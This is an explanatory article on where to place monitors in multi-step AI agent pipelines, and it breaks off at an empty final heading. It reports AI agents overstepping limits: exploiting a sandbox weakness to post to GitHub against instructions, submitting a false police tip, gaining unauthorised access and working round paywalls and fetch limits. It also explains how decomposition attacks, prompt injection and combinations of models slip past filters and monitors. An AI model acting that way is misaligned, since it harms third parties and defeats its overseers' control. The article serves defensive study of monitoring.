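# Monitoring intermediate artifacts versus final outputs in multi-step AI pipelines

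## What can be checked in a multi-step AI pipeline?

A multi-step AI pipeline is a sequence of steps in which one or more AI models turn a request into a result or an action. For example, if someone asks for a market survey or a repaired program, the system plans, searches, runs code and writes drafts before it delivers the result. Everything it produces along the way is an intermediate artifact, and the answer, file, image or completed change it delivers is the final output. A monitor is a separate system, usually another AI model, that reads some of this material and scores how suspicious it is. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the research group METR, AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors while they train, test and deploy AI systems.

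Even with a monitor in place, developers have to choose what it checks. Steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together, and a run that did damage can still produce a final output that shows no problems.

### The agent loop and the record it leaves

Many of these pipelines run as agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a tool call, which is a request to run a program or service. The tool's result is added to the conversation before the next step.

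Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the engineering of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt. If the model responds with a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

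The agent's main product is often the code it wrote or edited on the user's machine, though in its closing message it may say only that a file is ready. When the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so anyone who wants to check an early step later needs a separate log.

That log, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run, is the trace. Take a hospital analyst who asks an assistant for a report on asthma admissions by district. The trace might contain:

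- a plan: get last year's admissions, add district data, chart the rates;
- reasoning, the text a model writes while it works out what to do: "the admissions table has postcodes but no districts, and a public register might fill the gap";
- a tool call: a database query for date of birth, sex, postcode and diagnosis, without names;
- a tool result: the table that comes back;
- a second tool call: the download of a public register of residents, with names, dates of birth and postcodes;
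- partial code: a script that joins the two tables on the columns they share;
- a second tool result: the joined table, in which many diagnoses now stand beside a name;
- the final output: a four-page report with a chart of rates by district and no names in it.

The joined table re-identifies patients by attaching identities to records that had none, though nobody asked for that. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a similar problem. Each agent received two ten-row tables, one anonymous and one that identified its people, with exactly one person in both. The study excluded any case that an agent could solve from one table alone. When asked for ordinary analysis, with no mention of identifying anyone, Claude 4.5 named the match in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. Agents can therefore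 re-identify people without a malicious prompt, but these rates do not carry over to a hospital, because newer models have replaced both and real hospital tables hold thousands of near-duplicates that make matching harder.

### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices: its view, its cadence and its scoring function.

The view is the part of the trace that the monitor reads. It may be a single message, everything so far, or only the user's messages and the tool results. It may also include the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to written reasoning outperform monitors that read only actions, though *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed. Access to the reasoning depends on who runs the monitor. Codex's record holds reasoning as a readable summary plus an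 encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can open, so a customer's own monitor can read less of the reasoning than OpenAI's could.

Cadence is the set of points at which the monitor makes a judgement. The monitor can raise a flag only at those points, so if it judges only the agent's messages, it will never flag a tool result.

The scoring function turns what the monitor reads into a number. In most of Pramod and colleagues' experiments, a language model gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers average five such scores. The results depend heavily on what they ask the model to rate, such as the intent behind the conversation or the agent's current action. A score can also be a plain count. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems, measures privacy loss by extracting a patient's details from all the messages of a hospital visit and counting how many of the 205,504 patients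 in a registry fit them. The study treats ten or fewer matches as identifying, following the US Medicare agency's rule against publishing any table cell of fewer than 11 patients. A monitor could apply the same count to each row of the analyst's joined table.

### Four placements

A step check judges one artifact without the steps before it. In the asthma example, most of the artifacts look harmless on their own. The plan is about charts, the query requests no names, the register is public, and analysts routinely join tables on their common columns. The joined table is the only good opportunity to catch the problem, because it shows names next to diagnoses. Catching it there requires checking tool results, which are available only after the script has run.

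A cumulative check judges the current step together with all earlier steps. When the monitor reaches the script, it already has the columns of both tables and can infer that the output will pair names with diagnoses. It could also flag the agent too soon. At the time of the download, the agent might still have used the register for something harmless, such as counting residents per district. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls in the harm window, the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

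What a single check at the end of a pipeline can find depends on whether it covers the finished output or the completed trace. The four-page report contains only district rates, so it passes a check of the output. A check of the completed trace can find the join, but only after the joined table has been saved to disk.

Checks on the final output work better when the harm is in that output. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a health provider that wants to release case summaries without names. The provider first tests each summary with a simulated attacker that has outside knowledge, such as public registries. The test produces a shortlist of people that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, and the provider withholds or further redacts any summary whose shortlist is too short. If the analyst's report had described a single memorable patient, this kind of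 audit could have caught it, but it would not have covered the leftover table.

A check across sessions needs a stateful monitor, one that keeps evidence from earlier steps or sessions. Suppose the analyst extracts the admissions table on Monday and asks for the join on Thursday, in a new session. Thursday's trace contains a register and a join but no hospital query, so a cumulative check that starts afresh may treat the admissions table as an ordinary spreadsheet. A monitor that keeps a record for each user has both the query and the join. The same problem arises when one agent delegates the steps to several others. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads each helper's trace separately is no better off than a step check on the combined trace. They suggest monitoring the delegating agent's trace, since every request passes through that agent.

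### Measuring a monitor's errors

To turn scores into decisions, someone must set a threshold, the score at which the monitor flags an item. The invented counts below are for a monitor that gives only three possible scores and has scored 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless traces.

| Score | Harmful traces with this score | Harmless traces with this score | Recall with the threshold here | False-positive rate with the threshold here |
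|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 2% |
| 6 | 30 | 80 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 900 | 100% | 100% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 6 catches 30 more harmful traces and adds 80 false alarms.

AUC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here a harmful trace with a 9 scores above 980 of the 1,000 harmless traces and ties with 20, which gives 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.94 for a harmful trace with a 6 and 0.45 for one with a 2. Weighting these values by the share of harmful traces at each score gives 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.45, or about 0.92.

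A false-positive rate should always be stated as per trace or per step. A rate of 2 per cent per trace is tolerable in many settings, but 2 per cent per step means an average of one false alarm for each harmless trace of fifty steps. Test sets also contain a far higher proportion of misuse than real traffic does, so the ratio of true to false alarms in a table like this one makes the monitor look better than it would in use. Pramod and colleagues avoid that distortion by limiting false positives to 10 per cent of harmless traces and reporting recall at that level. That limit is generous, since they cite earlier work in which human reviewers could look at only 2 per cent of runs.

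### Blocking and reviewing

Recall and AUC don't measure when a monitor raises a flag, but the timing determines what anyone can do about it. With blocking, the script can't run until the monitor has scored it, so the joined table can be prevented from ever being created. With later review, someone finds the table in the log and deletes it, but this does little if the agent has already emailed it to a third party.

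*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a blocking check in OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read files and run local commands. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as use the network, a separate agent approves or denies the action. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewing agent judged the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of those denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

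Auto-review keeps interruptions few by leaving out 93 per cent of actions, but it can miss problems in those actions. Under similar rules, the analyst's assistant would need approval to download the register but not to perform the join, which touches only two local files. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may act inside the sandbox in ways that Auto-review never covers.

Some arrangements fall between blocking and review. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a whole run in progress and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the alarm was false. Developers also combine monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of the model's internal activations, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

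### Where the harm comes from

The joined table could have been produced in three ways. First, the analyst may have wanted the names all along and asked for them in pieces. This is a decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available agents with web search to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works. Li reports that existing safeguards do not reliably stop such work when it consists of benign-looking tasks.

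The analyst may instead be innocent, and the register's web page may contain a hidden instruction to match the rows and send them somewhere. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

An agent can also overreach without anyone intending it, as Ko and colleagues' agents did when they named people during routine analysis. OpenAI reports that its staff told a long-running model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The public contest the model was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that should have stopped it from posting there, and then posted its results. The contest's instructions were ordinary, and no attacker had planted them.

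Where the evidence of harm appears depends on the source of the harm. It is in the requests if the user is malicious, and in a tool result if someone planted an instruction there. If the agent overreached, the only evidence may be what it did. Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that both read the full history, but one rated the intent of the tasks and the other rated the agent's current action. On decomposition attacks, the intent monitor reached an AUC of 0.96 and the action monitor 0.95. On planted instructions, the intent monitor fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the action monitor reached 0.985. This is probably because the harmless traces contained the same planted text as the harmful ones, but the agent had declined to follow it, so a monitor that reacts to sinister wording flags both. The intent monitor's false-positive rate was at least 63 per cent at every useful threshold.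 There is reason for caution about the exact figures, because a single model wrote all the agents' replies in this benchmark and simulated the tools for many of the runs. The case for judging actions is still strong, since the agent's action is the only thing all three sources of harm have in common.

It is unclear whether overreach, where an agent goes too far unprompted, is harder to catch than a planted instruction. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overeagerness and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections. But the higher figure covers only three kinds of attack, and it drops to 90.2 per cent when they include destructive deletions and data tampering. Most of the evidence on where to place a monitor concerns malicious users and planted instructions, with much less on overreach.

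## How can harmless steps add up to harm?

In the asthma example, each step was routine. The patients lost their anonymity because one assistant took all the steps and the tables it used happened to fit together.

### The definition

Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack formally. Take a harmful goal h, such as identifying patients, and the requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ that a user sends. With ⊨ standing for "accomplishes", the requests form a decomposition attack on h if

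q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The requests achieve the goal together, but none achieves it alone. The same two conditions apply to an agent that overreaches if we substitute the agent's steps for the user's requests.

This makes harm a property of the whole set of steps. The register download looks the same whether it is part of a privacy breach or a population count, so no single label for it can be right in both cases. Even a step check that always determined correctly whether each request achieves h on its own would pass every request.

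In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a minimal version of the idea that harmless steps can add up to harm. Two agents each hold one of two capabilities, and a forbidden third becomes available only to someone with both. Spera notes that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades.

### A proof with two pieces

A small invented case shows how blind a step check can be. A hospital group has a north and a south region, and no patient appears in the other region's register. An assistant first loads one region's admissions (a1 is north, a2 is south) and then downloads one region's register (b1 is south, b2 is north). These four runs occur equally often:

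| Run | Admissions | Register | Result of joining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | North | South | No matches, harmless |
| a2, b2 | South | North | No matches, harmless |
| a1, b2 | North | North | Named patients, harmful |
| a2, b1 | South | South | Named patients, harmful |

A step check that reads only the admissions step gives harmful and harmless runs the same distribution of scores, because north admissions appear in half of each group. If it gives north a 7 and south a 3, a random harmful run outscores a random harmless one a quarter of the time and ties half the time, so the AUC is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Any other pair of scores gives the same result, and so does a check that reads only the register step. A more capable model would do no better, because the missing information is in the other step. A cumulative check that reads both steps can give matching regions a 10 and the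 rest a 1, for an AUC of 1.

Combining the verdicts of step checks helps a little. If a monitor flags south admissions and the north register, and a reviewer checks every run with at least one flag, the review covers both harmful runs and one of the two harmless ones. Recall is full, but the false-positive rate is 50 per cent, five times the limit that Pramod and colleagues allow. Choosing those two flags would also require knowing in advance which pairs were harmful.

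In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for pairs of agents. One agent sends a number, and its partner runs a dangerous program only if that number matches its own. Every agent is safe by itself, and so is every mismatched pair. No list of approved agents can satisfy the rule that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list, because every agent belongs to a safe mismatched pair. Every agent would have to be on the list, which would then also approve the unsafe matched pairs.

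### How close real tasks come

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested agents on tasks built to resemble this ideal. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or changing salaries, in a simulated company with a working database, file store, code repository and chat service. Each of seven agents received every task both whole and split into an average of six parts. A language model wrote the parts so that none would look harmful alone. After each part, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation but kept its changes to the company's files and databases.

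| Outcome | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined even one part, so agents refused individual parts less often than the table suggests. Depending on the agent, 67.9 to 97.2 per cent of failures to complete a split task occurred because the agent tried and could not do the work, rather than for safety reasons.

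The experiment split each task into parts and also removed the agents' memory of earlier parts. It had no condition in which the agents kept their history, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in refusals comes from forgetting. The tasks were also designed to be unusually easy to separate. In a comparison, three of the agents refused 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of split tasks on DecompBench, but 7.4 to 24.4 per cent on MT-AgentRisk, which adapts tasks from older benchmarks.

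Even in DecompBench, the individual parts reveal slightly more than those in the toy proof. Kothamasu and colleagues tested each part separately with three guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards classified about 97 per cent of the parts as benign. If they flag the other 3 per cent, and verdicts on different parts are independent, then 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent, of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged part. The value of that signal depends on how often the same guards flag parts of legitimate tasks.

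Harm can also happen in stages. In one of Pramod and colleagues' traces, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The email is harmful even before the agent reaches its final goal, and a step check could catch it. The harm window in their decomposition traces has a median length of ten messages, so a monitor often has several chances to intervene.

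The toy proof also overstates how well the cumulative check works. Epidemiologists get official approval to link patient records to registers, and the trace of an approved study can look just like the trace of a breach. The difference is the approval, which may not appear anywhere in the trace.

### Why no filter can be complete

Some limits on filtering apply even when nobody splits a request. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some specified way, unless all programs do or none do. Language models write programs, so no filter can sort everything they might write into permitted and forbidden behaviour without error.

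Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised ones with unlimited memory. They add an argument that holds for outputs of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible encoding a user asks for, and the filter has access only to the output, not to the user's chosen encoding. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that must catch forbidden content in every encoding has to block everything or allow everything.

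The conclusion depends on the model carrying out any encoding without mistakes. Models in 2023 often could not do this, though tools such as code interpreters bring it closer. Glukhov and colleagues say that this strict result would not cover a filter that also reads the user's inputs.

Neither argument gives an error rate. A filter can fail on contrived programs and still have high recall on the misuse people actually attempt.

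Another argument in the same paper applies more directly to pipelines. A user can collect permitted outputs in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. The filter may judge each output correctly and still miss the combined result, because it never evaluates the outputs together. But this works only if the user knows how to combine them. In the extreme case, a model that prints single letters provides no help, since anyone who can arrange the letters into a forbidden text must already have that text. The risk depends on how much of the difficult work the model has done before the user takes over.

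Franco and Gershenson extend the undecidability argument to agents with tools. They show that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and also let every other program through. Real agents have limited memory and their tools time out, so their safety is decidable in principle, provided that a computer can check the definition of danger. But verification is still impractical in the worst case. If an agent's context has room for ten entries with ten possible values each, a verifier that can only query the agent may need to examine more than ten billion contexts. These results apply to guarantees made in advance for any agent. Monitoring is much easier when it only has to score a run in progress and some errors are acceptable.

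### Measuring what leaks

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, a paper at the ICLR conference, drop the division into permitted and forbidden outputs and measure what an attacker learns. Let p₀ be the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ the belief afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

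With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 per cent gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

To test this, the researchers used 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that guard models had flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model could send up to six questions to a larger model protected by filters. Sending harmless-looking sub-questions yielded more information than an established jailbreaking method and triggered the filters less often. Some forbidden questions couldn't be split into useful sub-questions because the answer was a single fact.

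The paper then asks what a limit on each answer would achieve. If a defence keeps the expected leakage of every single answer below ε, the total over k answers is at most

kε + D,

where D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another, given what the attacker wants to know. Take ε = 0.05, which for an attacker who starts at 10 per cent allows a rise to about 14 per cent. If D is zero, twenty such answers can leak up to 1.0 in total, equivalent to a rise to about 57 per cent.

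D matters most when each piece reveals nothing on its own, as in the toy proof. Suppose the secret is whether two answers match, and the attacker starts with a 50 per cent belief that they do. Seeing either answer alone leaves that belief at 50 per cent, so each leaks nothing, but seeing both reveals the secret. All the leakage is in D, so limiting how much each answer leaks does not prevent it.

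Stricter limits make the model less useful to honest users. One defence in the paper gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise sends a safe reply that conveys nothing. The permitted value of t is ε divided by the worst leakage that any answer could cause. If the worst answer leaks 1.0 and ε is 0.05, users get a real answer one time in twenty. Keeping the total leakage to 0.05 over twenty answers would mean one real answer in 400, even with D at zero. This defence is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any defence of this type, honest users can learn little when the knowledge they want largely overlaps with the knowledge the defence has to withhold.

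### From answers to actions

These guarantees rest on assumptions that fit a chatbot better than an agent. The provider needs a full list of forbidden questions and the full range of beliefs that attackers might start with, and in practice it will have neither. The guarantees also cover only harm that comes from what the attacker learns. If an agent deletes a hospital's database, the attacker learns nothing, so the leakage is zero despite the damage. Random refusal also works poorly for actions, because a single success is enough to cause the harm. If a defence lets 5 per cent of deletion requests through at random, an attacker who tries twenty times has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one deletion.

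The bound on k answers assumes that the defence has no memory, because an attacker can always open a new conversation. That assumption is too pessimistic within one agent run, where a cumulative check can use the earlier steps.

Another limit in the 2023 argument was that the user had to know how to combine the pieces. Agents make this limit less reassuring because, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, a tool that receives a model's outputs may combine them itself. The asthma assistant did this without any expertise from the analyst. But the defender also benefits, because the combining now happens on a computer that the defender may control.

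### Where the pieces come together

The pieces can come together inside one trace, in a shared product that the defender holds, or in the user's hands.

In the asthma report, the pieces are assembled inside one trace, so the defender can see all of them but still has to recognise the harm. Franco and Gershenson describe this difficulty as a limit on what the monitor can compute. When separate agents hold the pieces, the difficulty is that each monitor sees only part of the task, so two perfect monitors could each approve their own agent's half. A monitor that reads every agent's context solves this, but the agents may belong to different organisations.

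In DecompBench, the steps of an attack add up in a shared product. The agents did not remember earlier parts of the task, but the results accumulated in the company's database and files. The researchers scored the attacks by inspecting that environment, and about three-quarters of their checks were fixed rules, such as whether a particular database row existed. The company's security staff could inspect the same records, but they would find it harder because, unlike the researchers, they would not know which row to look for. The harm might also be done by the time they looked. MOSAIC-Bench tests whether reviewers notice a vulnerability that builds up over several changes to another shared product, a codebase.

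If the user combines the outputs of several models, the defender can't inspect the final result. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, demonstrated this early, with models that are now obsolete. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that complied but often lacked the skill. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate vulnerability, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither managed much more than 3 per cent alone. The gain was smaller when the weak model was already competent, as with Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Opus. GPT-4 judged all these outputs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a jump from 3 to 43 per cent is too large to attribute to a lenient judge.

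Opus contributed only harmless work to these combinations. Its provider could have checked every output and the full trace of every conversation without finding the vulnerable code, which existed only on the attacker's side.

When all the pieces come from one account, the provider can try to infer the whole from them. Magnet and Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses address this problem. Kothamasu and colleagues warn that an attacker may instead use several accounts, or several companies' models, so that no single provider has all the pieces.

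### Parts with honest uses

Many of the individual steps are dual-use, so blocking them would also hinder honest people, who need them as much as attackers do. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at explaining server logs. It could prepare material for an attacker's weaker model, but it could also help developers fix bugs and spot malicious behaviour. DecompBench consists of ordinary office operations, such as querying a database or posting a message.

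Combining results is also common in normal work. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, examined 900 recorded runs from public tool-use benchmarks. In 42.6 per cent of them, at least one step needed several earlier results at once. A monitor that flagged every such step would flag a large share of normal work.

In the toy proof, the hospital group can stop both harmful runs by banning individual steps only if it bans at least two of the four. Even the least disruptive choice also stops half of the harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, the ban would stop about 500 harmless runs for each harmful one.

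This is a strong argument against refusing every part that someone could misuse, but a much weaker one against recording the parts. A monitor can note the register download, let it go ahead, and stop the script that would join the register to the admissions. But if the user combines the parts where the provider can't see, the provider has no later step to stop and must either withhold useful help or accept some misuse. Jones and colleagues recommend weighing a capability's benefits against its risks as a whole, and doing so again after release, because each new model creates new combinations.

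## What does a check of the final output miss?

An end check judges a run once, on either the finished output or the completed trace.

### The case for judging once

Checking only the final output produces fewer false alarms than checking every step. If each step's check has a 2 per cent false-positive rate and errors are independent, about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of harmless fifty-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. A final check with the same rate per run would flag only 2 per cent of them. The gap would be smaller in practice because false alarms tend to cluster in the same unusual runs.

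In an end check, reviewers also see the whole product, so they don't have to guess what the pieces will become. They can also ignore abandoned work. If the asthma assistant had written a script to join the two tables and then dropped the idea, a step check might have flagged the script, while an end check would cover only what the assistant delivered. When the product is code, reviewers can run tests on it, which they can't do with an unfinished function.

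A check of the final output assumes that the harm is in that output and that the defender still controls it. The check can fail because the harm happened before it ran, because a bad process produced a harmless-looking output, because the output is hard to judge without its input, or because the output becomes harmful only when combined with other pieces elsewhere.

### Harm that comes before the check

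On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site that collects tips from the public, and the model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness.

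Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's message, which included a claim to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

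Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

A check at the end of the run could not have prevented the submission, because the form took effect as soon as the model submitted it. But most of the 72 days passed because nobody had spotted the tip in the logs. An end check could have alerted Anthropic that night, and the police could have discarded the tip the next day. This would have mattered a great deal if the tip had reached a detective. As it turned out, a spam filter limited the damage, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part.

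Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of incident that had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic has nevertheless turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Late review can also miss an incident altogether. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed another set of transcripts, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened.

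Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic published that result 19 days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe than the break-ins. Still, a search of old logs finds only what people think to look for, in the logs they remember to include. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts earlier in some of the more serious cases. It blocks a flagged attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

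### Clean results from a bad process

Some of the other incidents Anthropic describes could have happened without leaving any sign in the final output. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

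If a model got around a paywall to obtain data, its answer can still be accurate and harmless to read. The problem is how the model got the data, which only the trace records. A reviewer who compared only the final outputs might even rate this run above one in which the model stopped and said it had no access.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in text: a model's written reasoning can contain harmful material even when its answer does not. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks how to get a prohibited item past airport security. The model refuses in its answer, but its reasoning has already described ways to do it.

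The researchers took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two public collections, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary chatbot conversations. They gave the prompts to four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. After discarding runs that lacked reasoning or an answer, they had 5,000 of a possible 7,972.

Three other models then labelled each prompt, piece of reasoning and answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. The benchmark is "evidence-grounded" because each model also had to quote the passage that supported its label. If no model in the majority quoted the text exactly, a human relabelled the item.

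Overall, 46 per cent of the reasoning and 45 per cent of the answers were unsafe. From these totals alone, the share of runs with unsafe reasoning and a safe answer could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if every unsafe answer followed unsafe reasoning, to 46 per cent, if no run had both unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer. Neither total applies to normal use, because 57 per cent of the prompts were unsafe and half the models had lost their refusal behaviour.

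The benchmark is more informative about whether existing guard models can detect harm in reasoning at all. Wu and colleagues tested 18 of them and reported F1 scores, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). The table gives the scores for five guards and the approximate score of a hypothetical guard that flags everything.

| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | F1 on reasoning |
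|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| LlamaGuard-4-12B | 66.5 | 62.9 | 50.7 |
| Flags everything | 73 | 62 | 63 |

For 14 of the 18 guards, prompts were the easiest to judge and reasoning the hardest. Scores on prompts are higher partly because F1 rises when more of the items are harmful. Comparing answers with reasoning is fairer, since almost equal shares of each were unsafe. From answers to reasoning, the best guard loses about two points, Qwen3Guard-8B eight and WildGuard ten. At least six of the 18 guards score lower on reasoning than a guard that flags everything. Developers who want to check reasoning therefore can't assume that a guard built for prompts and answers will work well on it.

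The guards were also poor at showing where the problem was. The best guard reached an F1 of only 14.9 on reasoning when the researchers compared the words it quoted as evidence with the reference passages. This may understate the guards' ability, since several passages may justify the same verdict. But a reviewer would probably still have to read much of the reasoning to check a flag.

Whether unsafe reasoning behind a refusal does harm depends on who can read it. If the user can, a check of the final answer misses a leak. If the provider hides the reasoning, nothing harmful reaches the user, and blocking the run would only withhold a proper refusal. Actions are different, because a model that gets into a paid database without paying has done so whatever its final answer contains.

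### Outputs that need their inputs

Suppose the hospital analyst still has the joined table open and asks the assistant which row belongs to the mayor. The assistant's reply, "row 212", identifies a patient, but a monitor that reads only the reply has almost nothing to judge. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encodings covers the extreme case, where any innocent text could carry a forbidden one.

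Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of guarding a chatbot. The older system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read only the model's output. The newer system had a single "exchange classifier" that read the prompt, then checked the answer in batches as the model wrote it, with access to the conversation throughout.

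Testers looked for ways to get past each system and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. An answer counted only if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as one from an unguarded model. The researchers set both systems' thresholds so that each refused 0.1 per cent of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the newer system did not gain its advantage by refusing more.

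| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a method | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Model under guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Classifier that read the answers | A smaller internal model | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 |

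The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities were distributed at random in proportion to the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. A later version, which also read answers together with their prompts, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate. Pooling it with the first exchange classifier lowers the probability of a difference this large by chance to about 8 per cent, although the researchers had changed the questions and the testers' rewards by then.

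The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference between the classifiers is a bigger concern. The exchange classifier was larger and also saw more context, so the experiment can't show how much context contributed to halving the rate. Context very plausibly helps, since some outputs can't be understood without it.

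Attackers also get less accurate answers when they disguise their requests and the model's replies. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 and 32.3 per cent under two methods of disguise. Neither method produced outputs that can only be understood alongside the input, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy attackers would lose by hiding from an output check that way. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

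### Harm that forms outside the pipeline

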